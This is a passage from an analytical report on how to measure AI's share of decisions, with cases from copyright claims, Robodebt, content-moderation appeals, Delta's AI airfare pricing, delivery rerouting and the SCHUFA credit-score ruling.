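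These figures show how small the human share is, but not whether people file fewer claims than they did before Content ID. Even if they do, automated claims that replaced human ones can be only a small part of the total. The 4,564 rights holders who actively used Content ID in 2024 averaged about 1,300 claims a day each, and few would have paid staff to find that many videos.

Most of the videos would not have been worth the effort. By 2024 Content ID had paid out just over $12 billion since its launch. It made more than 4 billion claims in 2023 and 2024, so the average claim earned at most about $3, and probably much less once earlier claims are included. This fits the prediction that when decisions take less effort, they extend to cases with lower stakes.

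A removal request takes a video down, but Content ID also lets rights holders leave it up and collect its advertising revenue, which they chose to do in over 90% of claims. Someone who would once have ignored a song in the background of a holiday video can now take a few cents from it. The uploader loses that income, so these new decisions can matter to a creator with many such videos even when each is worth little to the rights holder.

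Google Search has seen a similar rise in removal requests. By the end of 2025, rights holders had reported 15.8 billion web addresses to Google, with about a third of those reports made in that year alone. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* compares more than 5 billion requests in 2025 with 250,000 takedown notices a year 15 years earlier. That would be a 20,000-fold increase, but the 2025 figure counts web addresses, and one notice can list many, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

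Automated reporting created much of the work for automated review. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the 2025 reports using automated tools. Google doesn't disclose much about how it handles reports, but people could not review 14 million addresses a day, so software probably makes most of the decisions. Google removed 54% of the addresses from its search results. Another 35%, or 1.7 billion decisions, concerned pages that were not in its index, so nobody could yet have found them through Google. It put those addresses on a list to keep them out in future.

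People could not have produced the 2025 reports at a similar cost, so most of Google's decisions on them are additions. If either side stopped using automated tools, the other would have far fewer decisions to make. Exchanges between automated systems can therefore multiply additions even when the number of people making requests does not grow.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Governments can have unexamined cases too. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing tax records with the earnings that recipients had reported. *The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023) recounts that in 2016 the responsible minister boasted that the scheme's online system was starting 20,000 compliance interventions a week, up from 20,000 a year. Both figures count interventions, so the increase was 52-fold.

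The benefits department could go from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week only because it had a large backlog of mismatched records. A computer can quickly find that two records disagree, but finding out why takes much longer, since a recipient may have reported everything correctly. The tax office supplied five years of data in one transfer, and the new system could act on 100,000 mismatches in five weeks, which would have taken five years at the old rate.

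The system was so fast because it skipped checking why the records disagreed. Instead, it spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$30,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed on benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$2,500 every month, so they appeared to have hidden A$15,000 of earnings while claiming benefits.

The system used simple arithmetic, not AI, so a cap on AI's share of decisions would not have restrained it. The government had considered using AI, but the national science agency's data unit warned that the data might not be good enough. The government instead used fixed rules and issued debts without anyone reviewing them.

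At 20,000 a week, the system would start about 1.04 million interventions a year. If these included all 20,000 a year that staff used to handle, the displacement rate was only about 2%. Yet the inquiry into the scheme found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm it did, so losing those few human checks mattered a great deal.

The added decisions also had high stakes for the people concerned. The government raised A$1.7 billion from around 400,000 people, an average of A$4,250 each. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with social security law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

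### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Under the Digital Services Act, users can ask a platform to reconsider a restriction. In the Act's first two years, they appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

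Appeals create further decisions. Roblox received 3.13 million complaints from EU users in 2025, compared with 2.56 million measures it had taken on its own initiative. Complaints outnumbered these measures because users can also appeal against action prompted by another user's report. Roblox relies on people to handle appeals, so its automated moderation has probably created many human decisions. It fully or partly reversed 13% of the decisions that users complained about, including 32% for content removals and 11% for account suspensions and terminations.

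Platforms sometimes treat a low reversal rate as evidence of accuracy. Responding to criticism of its moderation, TikTok (2026) described the share of removed videos it restored, fewer than 5%, as data about accuracy. But a platform usually reverses a decision only after somebody objects or it looks again, so mistakes that nobody catches are counted as correct decisions.

The size of the gap is easy to see with a little algebra. Let *a* be the fraction of decisions that people appeal against, *r* the fraction of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the fraction of unappealed decisions that are wrong. If appeals reach the right answer, the overall error rate is

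*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

In 2025 uploaders disputed 0.51% of Content ID claims and won 67% of those disputes, so 0.34% of all claims were successfully disputed. The overall error rate also depends on *u*, the share of the undisputed 99.49% that were wrong. If every undisputed claim was right, 0.34% of all claims were wrong. If one in five undisputed claims was wrong, about 20% of all claims were wrong. The dispute statistics would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate *u*.

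Appealed decisions are also a poor sample of all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The EU's 30% reversal rate therefore doesn't mean that 30% of all restrictions were wrong. A reversal may not mean that anyone found a mistake. An uploader wins a Content ID dispute if the rights holder doesn't respond within 30 days, and Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study in which 21 of 29 disputes ended that way.

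Many people with valid objections probably stay silent. The amount at stake may be too small to justify the trouble, or they may not understand the process. On YouTube, appealing also risks a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, because the rights holder can respond with a formal removal request. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, uploaders appealed only 6% of the 1.4 million disputes they lost on claims from the second half of 2023. Yet more than half of all appeals on claims from that period succeeded.

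Robodebt offers a rare look at decisions that people did not overturn individually. Many recipients had paid their debts by the time the government abandoned averaging, and anyone judging the debts by successful appeals would have considered those ones valid. But the method was at fault, so the debts had no sound basis whether or not the recipient had objected.

The way a company counts mistakes can greatly change its error rate. In the European Commission's report on scanning for child abuse material, Meta gave an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, which it calculated by dividing the 1,800 items it restored by the 1.5 million it had acted on. The social app Yubo gave 13%, based on its moderators' reviews of cases its software had flagged. Yubo was also looking for new material and for adults grooming children, which are harder to detect than copies of known images. The two rates are therefore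 a poor basis for judging which company's system was better.

Appeals are even less useful for finding violations that software missed, since the person who posted the material has no reason to object. Facebook's figures for the second half of 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues compiled, show how little these mistakes can affect overall accuracy. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall of only 52%, which means its systems caught about half of the violations. Accuracy was high because nearly everything people post is acceptable and correctly leaving it alone counts as an accurate decision, so scanning more harmless material makes a system's accuracy look better.

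A better test is to check cases whose correct answer is known, whether or not anyone complained. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded recordings and compositions to YouTube after establishing their copyright status. Content ID generally recognised the music well, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because rights holders had supplied incomplete or unverified information about what they owned. The 99.49% of claims nobody disputed therefore cannot all count as correct, though the result doesn't show that half of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong, because the test uploads were not a random sample of YouTube videos.

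## Individual prices and continuous rescheduling

In content moderation, AI added decisions by reaching cases that nobody had examined. AI can also add decisions where people already decide every case. One way is to decide separately for each person, as when a shop replaces its list price with a price for each customer. Another is to decide more often, as when a company reworks a delivery route every few minutes instead of once a morning.

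### From one price to millions

Suppose a grocery chain sells 1,000 products in 10 shops. Managers review each product's price once a month and charge the same in every shop, so they make 1,000 pricing decisions a month.

The chain then lets an AI system set a separate price for each product in each shop every day. Each product now has 300 prices in a 30-day month instead of one, and the AI makes 300,000 decisions. Later the chain moves its customers to an app, where the AI sets prices for each shopper. If each shop has 500 shoppers a day and each looks at 40 products, the AI sets 6 million prices a month.

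| Pricing method | Human decisions a month | AI decisions a month | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list price | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| A price for each shop and day | 1,000 | 300,000 | 99.7% |
| A price for each shopper | 1,000 | 6,000,000 | 99.98% |

The managers still choose all 1,000 list prices, which the AI uses as its starting point. But customers may no longer pay the list price, so people could disagree about whether the AI has only added decisions or has also replaced the managers' decisions.

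The total also depends on which prices count. If each shopper buys 10 of the 40 products they look at, the AI sets 6 million prices but customers pay only 1.5 million of them.

### Delta's 3%

Delta Air Lines is unusual because it has itself given a figure for AI's share of its pricing. Airlines have varied their prices by route and date for decades. Leff (2026) explains in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs And Set A Different Ticket* that one group of staff traditionally sets a grid of fares and another decides which of those fares stay on sale. Delta wants to merge the two jobs so that software generates one price for a particular request at a particular moment. It has been testing a system from Fetcherr, an Israeli company that sells AI pricing to airlines.

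On a July 2025 call with investors, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said that Fetcherr's system was at "about 3% of domestic" and that the goal was about 20% by the end of the year. AlphaStreet's *Delta Air Lines, Inc (DAL) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) shows that he did not specify what the 3% was a share of.

Journalists and analysts gave Delta's percentages different denominators. Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025) describes the 3% as a share of domestic fares, and PhocusWire describes it as a share of the domestic network. AltexSoft's *Delta’s AI-Powered Pricing Now Covers 3% of Flight Inventory* describes it as a share of domestic inventory, meaning what the airline has for sale. AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices* describes the 20% goal as one-fifth of all domestic flights.

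AI's share of decisions can vary widely depending on which of these totals is used. For example, an airline with 100 routes might let AI price three of them. These busy routes account for 800 of the 10,000 tickets it sells each day. The AI changes the price on each of its routes every hour, while analysts change prices twice a day on each of the other 97. The last row of the table shows what happens if the AI instead sets a new price for every search, with 10 searches for each ticket sold.

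| What is counted | Total | AI's part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Tickets sold in a day | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Price changes in a day, with hourly AI changes | 266 | 72 | 27% |
| Prices set in a day, with an AI price for each search | 8,194 | 8,000 | 98% |

AI prices the same three routes throughout. A regulator that capped AI's share at 20% would allow the arrangement if it counted routes or tickets, but not if it counted price changes.

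The trend is uncertain for the same reason. Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI that determines* (2025) reports that the share had tripled in nine months. But the analyst who asked Hauenstein for an update recalled the earlier figure as 1% "of the network", without mentioning domestic flights. If that meant the worldwide network, and if half the network was domestic and the whole test took place there, AI's domestic share would already have been 2% and would since have grown by half rather than tripled.

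In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter, three senators asked Delta whether the 20% referred to advertised fares, purchased fares, routes or something else. They also asked how many passengers a day were shown fares that the system had set or informed, and how many bought them. Those two counts would have been more useful than the percentage because they would have shown how many people the system affected, whatever total the percentage was based on. Delta (2025) replied ten days later without answering either question. It said it was also testing Fetcherr's system in international markets, which a share of domestic pricing does not cover.

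In a November 2025 letter, 24 members of the House repeated the question about the unit and complained that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

Delta does not appear to have published a newer share or said whether it reached 20%. On the company's first results call after the deadline, neither Hauenstein nor the chief executive, Ed Bastian, mentioned the goal in their opening remarks (FactSet, *Delta Air Lines, Inc. (DAL) Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026). In August 2026, Fisher's *Delta’s AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny* still cited only the 2025 target.

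Leff thinks the machine's ability to keep repricing while human analysts sleep is what matters strategically, not the percentage. This is a fair criticism of the 3% as a measure of delegation, because a share of routes or fares stays the same when the AI goes from repricing them once a day to repricing them every minute.

### Who decides Delta's fares

Delta has described its system in two ways, which imply different kinds of growth in the number of pricing decisions. In November 2024, Hauenstein described to investors a future price available on a given flight, at a given time, "to you, the individual". That would replace one fare offered to many shoppers with a separate price for each. Hauenstein also called the AI a "super analyst" that works around the clock and, according to PaxEx.Aero, uses "the same inputs that an analyst sees today". Such a system would make existing pricing decisions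 more often.

The second kind of growth is considerable even if software works no faster than a person. A full-time analyst works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so software working at the same pace around the clock would make 4.2 times as many decisions. The extra decisions are additions unless the airline would otherwise have hired people for nights and weekends. They probably also have lower stakes, because demand for a March flight rarely changes much between 3:00 and 3:10 a.m. in January.

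Delta denied the first kind of growth in its reply to the senators, writing that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". It said that its fares depend on criteria such as the route, how early the customer books and whether the ticket is refundable, and that anyone who meets the criteria can get the same fare.

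Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by a group of researchers and former government technologists, points out that Delta's denial depends on what "personal data" means. Companies often limit the term to obvious identifiers such as names and email addresses, which would leave out a shopper's device or browsing. Prices could also differ between people without any personal data, if the system used attributes that correlate with willingness to pay, such as approximate location and browser type. The brief doesn't show that Delta does this. Leff calls Delta's answer misleading but accepts that its current system doesn't use an individual's circumstances or past purchases.

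The number of pricing decisions depends more on how finely an airline divides its customers than on whether it uses their personal data. An airline may use no personal data when it sets a price for everyone who searches from a phone in Atlanta on a Tuesday evening, but it would set an enormous number of prices if it had a separate one for every such group. Fetcherr has described the future of pricing as a move from "segments of thousands" to "segments of one".

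The numerator is also uncertain. In its letter, Delta calls the system a decision-support tool whose recommendations analysts "oversee and fine-tune". If the analysts make the final choice, and a decision belongs to whoever makes that choice, AI's share of Delta's pricing was 0%, not 3%. But Delta also wrote that it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. If 10 million of those were domestic, 3% would be 300,000 fares, far too many for analysts to consider one by one. Any percentage would do less to settle who decides than the answers to two questions from the House members: whether Delta accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default, and whether it has automated acceptance for any part of its pricing.

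Analysts also could not have set all those fares by hand before. Delta wrote that airlines have used pricing systems for more than three decades, so Fetcherr's AI has probably taken over some work from older software. Those prices are not new decisions, but software rather than people set them before.

### The Instacart price test

A test of Instacart, a grocery delivery service, provides better evidence that prices differ from one person to the next. In September 2025, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers add the same products from the same shops to their online carts at the same time. Differences in price therefore could not be due to the shop or the timing.

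About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some had as many as five. The highest price for a product averaged 13% more than the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79, depending on the shopper.

A handful of people seeing different prices at once is enough to prove that several prices existed, so using volunteers rather than a random sample of shoppers hardly weakens the main finding. The test gave weaker evidence of why a particular person saw a particular price. Instacart said that the price tests were randomised and did not target anyone personally. Fisher reports that the company ended the tests after a backlash.

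If Instacart's account is right, there were far fewer decisions than one might infer from the number of different prices. Software that randomly assigns each shopper one of five egg prices uses no information about the shopper, so it makes no decision about any individual in the sense used here. The decisions were which five prices to try and, later, which to keep. If the software had chosen each shopper's price from their past purchases, it would have made one decision per shopper, though shoppers could not have told the difference from their screens.

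Counting pricing decisions publicly would therefore require access to the pricing system. Consumer Reports could show from outside that prices varied, but an outsider who saw a thousand shoppers pay a total of five different prices could not tell whether to count five decisions or a thousand.

### Pricing laws

Legislators have responded to individual prices by regulating the information that goes into them. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025 after a court challenge, requires many businesses to display a notice with the price when an algorithm has used the customer's personal data to set it. A shop may set as many such prices as it likes, as long as it discloses them.

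The number of prices still matters for enforcement, because the state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A shop that wrongly omits the notice from a million prices risks a far larger penalty than one that omits it from a single price. But the law doesn't limit the number of prices or compare AI's prices with those that people set.

A California law in force since January 2026 addresses a different problem. It restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms to coordinate prices among competitors. The danger is that several companies rely on one system, even if that system sets few prices. The House members raised the same worry about Fetcherr, which also works for Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and other airlines.

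Leff reports that by August 2026 several more states were passing laws on personalised pricing, but argues that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides them for airlines. Leff adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which has warned retailers against using private data to raise prices, has no authority over unfair practices by airlines. The Department of Transportation has that authority. If Leff is right, the new rules largely don't apply to the company that published a share of AI pricing.

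Neither the New York law nor the California law depends on AI's share of pricing decisions. Regulators can therefore decide whether a price used personal data without first settling whether the total is fares, flights or searches, which was the problem with Delta's figure.

### Plans that software keeps revising

Airlines reprice continuously, and Delta told the senators that it was also evaluating AI to help its crew schedulers anticipate where they will need replacements. Bastian has since spoken of using AI to manage crews, weather and fuel. Leff describes the aim as replacing slow human decisions with constant machine-made ones.

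In continuous rescheduling, or re-optimisation, software works out a new plan for the remaining work each time new information arrives, such as a traffic jam, a cancelled order or a sick driver. The new plan starts from where everyone is now. The software compares it with the current plan and, if the improvement is large enough, sends new instructions to the people affected. Otherwise they carry on, and may never know that the software had worked out another plan.

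The delivery company UPS originally used its routing software, ORION, to plan each driver's route before the day began. A later version also recalculates routes during the day as traffic and pickups change. Much of this software predates today's AI and uses conventional mathematical optimisation.

Suppose a delivery company has 100 vans on eight-hour shifts and recalculates each route every 10 minutes. That makes 48 plans per van each day, or 4,800 across the fleet. If one plan in 20 changes what the driver does next, drivers receive 240 new instructions a day. Dispatchers make 60 decisions a day about problems the software can't handle.

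| What is counted | Human decisions | AI decisions | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, recalculated every 10 minutes | 60 | 4,800 | 98.8% |
| Plans, recalculated every 5 minutes | 60 | 9,600 | 99.4% |
| Changed instructions | 60 | 240 | 80% |

An engineer can double the number of plans by changing one setting. The number of changed instructions would probably rise by much less, because a road that was clear five minutes ago is usually still clear.

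Costs also widen the gap between the two counts. Computing a plan may cost a cent, but interrupting a driver takes time and can cause mistakes. If each interruption costs the equivalent of $2, it is worth checking for a better route whenever the check should save more than a cent on average, but worth changing the route only if the new one saves more than $2. Cheaper computing lowers only the first threshold. Planners also have reason to limit changes because constantly changing schedules are hard to follow, a problem operations researchers call schedule nervousness.

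Keeping a route after looking at new traffic data is a choice based on information about the case, even if no instruction changes, just as letting a chat message through is a choice when software has screened it. A plan that changes nothing can also be consequential, for instance if it keeps a van on a road that is about to flood. The number of plans computed measures how often software exercised judgment, while the number of changed instructions is closer to what workers experience. For employees whose shifts move, the number of changes is what matters, and some laws already make employers pay for such changes.

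Neither count measures how much human judgment the software replaced. If dispatchers used to plan 100 routes each morning, at most 100 of the 4,800 plans replace theirs, which gives a displacement rate of about 2%. But drivers also made decisions on the road. A driver who knew that a street was blocked at school closing time would reorder the stops without telling anyone. When software takes over these adjustments, it replaces decisions that were never recorded, so its decisions would look like additions in the company's logs. The true displacement rate could therefore be much higher than 2%.

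### Ninety-six electricity prices a day

Regulation can also increase the total, as it did in the European electricity market. In the day-ahead market, generators and buyers submit bids for the following day, and an algorithm matches them in a single auction that covers most of Europe. For deliveries before 1 October 2025, the auction generally produced one price for each hour in each price zone. For deliveries from that date, it produces one for each quarter-hour.

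A zone that had 24 prices a day now has 96, which raises its yearly total from 8,760 to 35,040. The auction still takes place once a day, so the count rises fourfold only if it is a count of prices rather than auctions. This increase involved no improvement in AI and no loss of human work. The matching algorithm is conventional optimisation software, and nobody calculated these prices by hand before.

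The shorter interval exists because solar output can climb steeply within an hour, and an hourly price averages over the climb. Quarter-hourly prices give generators, battery operators and large consumers a reason to adjust within the hour. They also multiply the choices a trader could make, which favours bidding by software, although traders in many countries can still bid by the hour.

The number of extra prices that change anyone's behaviour depends on how prices vary within the hour and how quickly plants can respond. A gas plant that needs at least €80 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs will run at an hourly price of €100. If the four quarter-hourly prices are €90, €95, €105 and €110, it still runs throughout, so four prices lead to the same action as one. If they are €60, €90, €110 and €140, the average is again €100, but a plant that could stop and start freely would shut down for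 the first quarter-hour. A plant that takes an hour to start would probably keep running through it at a loss. The same 96 prices can therefore lead to many new instructions for a battery and none for an older power station.

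## What counts as one decision and when it is new

Europe's day-ahead electricity auction went from 24 prices a day to 96 because its operators shortened the interval. Most other fields have no agreed interval, so anyone calculating AI's share must first choose what counts as one decision. Calculating the displacement rate also requires saying which decisions are new.

### Three ways to count medical AI

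*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) sets out three possible units for hospitals. The smallest is a model output, such as a risk score or a treatment flag, whether or not a clinician ever sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of these. A larger unit is a recommendation that a clinician responds to. Hospitals could count those directly if their electronic records marked them, but most records don't. The largest is a patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Hospitals can already estimate how many of these occur, but the count doesn't distinguish a visit where AI did something trivial from one where it drove the main clinical judgment.

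Suppose a hospital has 6,000 patient encounters a month, and AI is active in 3,600 of them. Its clinicians make 60,000 decisions about diagnosis and treatment, 9,000 of them in response to an AI recommendation. The models also produce 360,000 outputs, most of them in the background. Eighteen patients come to harm in encounters where AI is active.

| Unit | Total | AI's part | AI's share | Harms per AI unit |
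|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 6,000 | 3,600 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Clinicians' decisions | 60,000 | 9,000 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Model outputs and clinicians' decisions | 420,000 | 360,000 | 86% | 0.005% |

A smaller unit doesn't always give AI a higher share, since the middle of the three units gives the lowest. If each decision belongs to whoever makes the final choice, AI's share of clinicians' decisions is zero.

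Santoro wants a denominator for a different purpose, to turn counts of harm into rates. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or hospitals may be using twice as much AI. Nobody has the total needed to calculate a rate, and counting it would still leave the problem of a total that grows. If the hospital ran its models twice as often, they would produce 720,000 outputs. AI's share of the last total would rise from 86% to 92%, and harms per output would halve. Even if every patient received the same care, a regulator watching the share would conclude that the hospital had delegated more, and one watching the harm rate would conclude that its AI had become safer.

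Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely avoid the measurement problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Miles driven also don't increase just because the car's software recalculates its steering more often.

Hiring has no such unit. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody records how many hiring decisions AI shapes. Even with better records, people could still disagree about AI's share, because it depends on whether each application or each hire counts as a decision. If software rejects 200 of the 250 applicants for a job, and a manager considers the other 50 and hires one, AI has made 80% of the decisions by the first count and none by the second.

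Governments often lack even a list of their AI systems. In the Netherlands, only 5% of reported government AI systems appear in the public register (Mark and Morison, 2025, *Governing AI Decision-Making*).

### Two hundred food decisions a day

Human decisions are no easier to count than AI ones. Health campaigns and journalists have repeated for nearly 20 years that people make more than 200 food decisions a day, mostly without noticing. The figure comes from *Mindless Eating* (Wansink and Sobal, 2007).

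The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* explains how Wansink and Sobal reached the figure of 200. They asked 154 people how many decisions about eating and drinking they made in a day, and the average was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions went into a typical meal, asking separately about when, what, how much, where and with whom. Multiplying those answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day gave an average of 226.7. They took the difference of 212.3 as a measure of mindless decisions. Their 2006 draft reports slightly different figures from 139 people, 14.76 from one general question and 219.0 from 18 specific ones.

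Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, attribute the extra 200 decisions to the way the question was asked. People tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately than when they estimate the whole at once, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. Journals have retracted 18 of Wansink's other articles but not this one, and the critics object to its design but don't allege misconduct.

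Their argument discredits the higher figure, but 14.4 is also a guess from memory and may be wrong too. Claassen and her colleagues add that theories of decision-making offer little guidance on what a food decision is. They would define such decisions in a specific context and focus on those that matter for a person's goals, such as the choice between salad and pasta for someone trying to lose weight.

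Wansink and Sobal's draft points to a real difficulty, which is that people tend to count choosing a food as a decision but overlook decisions to start or stop eating. Someone who looks over a vending machine and walks away may not think of that as a food decision. By contrast, software that recalculates a van's route and leaves it unchanged can log every calculation.

Any share that takes AI decisions from a log and human decisions from memory therefore combines two different units. Suppose a diet app makes 50 choices a day for a user who makes the same food decisions as the average participant. With the same app and the same meals, AI's share is 78% if we count 14.4 decisions a day for the user and 18% if we count 226.7.

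### When a score is a decision in law

Judges have had to settle at which step in a chain a decision takes place. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right against solely automated decisions, but the regulation doesn't define "decision".

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people by estimating how likely they are to repay, based on others with similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

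The CJEU disagreed. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a sufficiently serious effect. The judges held that a credit score can meet all three conditions by itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid the requirements of Article 22. The applicant might then be unable to get an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have to give one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. After the ruling, a score that plays this determining role is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

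The ruling affects the count because it can treat a decision as automated even when a person signs the refusal. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 scores in a month. Lenders follow 6,000 of them almost automatically and treat the other 4,000 as one factor among many, and their staff sign off every loan decision. If we attribute each decision to whoever makes the final choice, people made all 10,000, but on the CJEU's reasoning, software probably made 6,000 of them. The agency couldn't work out that number from its own records, because it depends on how the lenders used the scores.

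The total is also uncertain, because a score and the signature that follows it could count as one decision or two. If they count as one, software made 6,000 of 10,000 decisions, or 60%. If they count as two, software made 6,000 and people made 10,000, so AI's share is 37.5%. The CJEU did not have to choose between these totals, because each affected person holds the right individually.

Mark and Morison define algorithmic decision-making by its endpoint, where data and analysis produce an outcome someone can act on, and they include systems to which people delegate only part of the authority. This definition would sensibly count hundreds of intermediate calculations as one decision. But SCHUFA and the CJEU disagreed about where the endpoint was, with SCHUFA placing it at the bank's decision and the court placing it at the credit score.

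Article 22 could still change as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

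### How platforms label automation

Companies can apply the same label differently even when a law requires them to report automation. Large platforms describe their moderation to the EU in statements about individual restrictions and in periodic summary reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025, the first period in which the summary reports had to follow a common template.

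Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but labeled none of their 237 million individual statements as fully automated. The database also allows the label "partially automated", and when Trujillo and colleagues counted those decisions as automated, Facebook's two filings nearly agreed. The company probably described much the same moderation in both places but drew the line between "partially" and "fully" automated differently.

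Pinterest labelled about 99% of its statements as partially automated decisions, while its summary report put the solely automated share very high. Going by these labels, AI's share of Pinterest's statements is at most about 1% if only fully automated decisions count as AI's, and at least about 99% if partially automated ones count too. Pinterest filed 169 million of the eight largest social platforms' 630 million statements, so counting Pinterest's partially automated decisions raises AI's share for the whole group by about 27 percentage points.

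Two sources can agree on the total number of actions and still disagree on the share that was automated. For advertisements, YouTube reported 49.0 million actions in the database and 48.3 million in its summary, but the summary attributed far more of them to automation. In other cases the totals conflict too. YouTube's summary lists 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against users' content, while the database has only 170,000. X files individual statements only about illegal content, so its 220,000 statements cover only a fraction of the nearly 21 million actions in its summary. X labelled almost all of those statements as involving no automation, yet it typically acted on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

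Similar conflicts appeared before the new template was introduced. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found them in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023. In the newer study, Trujillo and colleagues ask for explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation.

A good definition would have to handle some awkward cases. A moderator may spend two seconds approving a removal that software proposed. Another moderator may study one video carefully and remove it, after which software removes 10,000 copies. The second case could count as one human decision, 10,001 human decisions, or one human decision and 10,000 automated ones.

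### Whether dividing a rule creates new decisions

How many decisions does a person make by settling many cases at once? This question applies to pricing as well as to the 10,000 copies. Suppose a manager charges all 1,000 customers $10 for an item, and the shop then lets AI set a separate price for each.

One view is that all 1,000 prices are new decisions. Nobody used to consider what a particular customer should pay, so nobody has lost a decision they used to make. The manager may even keep setting a list price of $10.

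The opposing view is that the manager did decide that each customer would pay $10. That decision used to set the price for 1,000 sales and now sets it for none, so the AI has replaced one large decision with many small ones. The displacement rate depends on whether the manager's price counts as one decision or as one for each sale.

| How the manager's price counts | Replacements among the AI's 1,000 decisions | ρ |
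|---|---|---|
| As a decision the manager still makes | 0 | 0 |
| As one decision the manager has lost | 1 | 0.001 |
| As one lost decision for every sale it settled | 1,000 | 1 |

Criminal sentencing provides an example from before AI. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes how some American laws once made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances before imposing it. Judges gained discretion over cases that a rule had previously settled. Their decisions were new, but legislators had also lost the power to fix the outcome in advance. Here power passed between people, whereas in the shop some of it passes to software.

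Those who think the AI has only added decisions can reply that the manager has kept the power that matters, which is to choose what the AI should aim for and how far it may go. If the AI must stay within 5% of a $10 list price, the manager still determines at least $9.50 of what every customer pays. A good pricing system may also carry out the manager's aims better than a single price did.

That reply works only while the limits are tight. If the AI may charge anything from $5 to $20, the list price is a poor guide to what customers will pay. How much the manager has lost is therefore partly a factual question, which an auditor could investigate by comparing the prices customers paid with the prices the manager set.

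The divided-rule argument can also lead us to count too many AI decisions as replacements for human ones. Chat services used to deliver every message without screening it. If delivering everything was a rule that someone had chosen, then software that screens billions of messages a day has replaced billions of human decisions. That is hard to believe, because no person could have read all those messages.

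Its defenders can answer that the manager looked at the price every month and could have changed it, while a service that couldn't read its messages had no real alternative to delivering them. By that reasoning, a rule counts as a human decision if somebody considered the alternatives and kept reviewing it. This distinction is reasonable, but many rules are hard to classify. For example, the manager of an office that pays every small claim may have chosen that policy deliberately and then not thought about it for ten years.

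In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed public agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once judged cases individually. As software took over, their discretion passed to a smaller group of people who designed the systems and turned the law into code. Software could then make 100% of the decisions even though these people had settled the outcomes in advance.

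This suggests a third description of the shop. All 1,000 prices come from one pricing model, so the developer's rule has replaced the manager's, and the manager has lost influence to the developer. If the shop buys its pricing system from an outside company, the developer may not work at the shop.

But the comparison with the Dutch agencies is weaker for AI that learns from data. The designers of a grants system could work out what it would pay any applicant by reading its rules. Cen and Raghavan point out that adding one data point to a model's training data can, in some cases, completely change its predictions. The developer of such a pricing model chooses the data and the objective but may not know what it will charge a particular customer, so the developer may not gain all the discretion that the manager loses.

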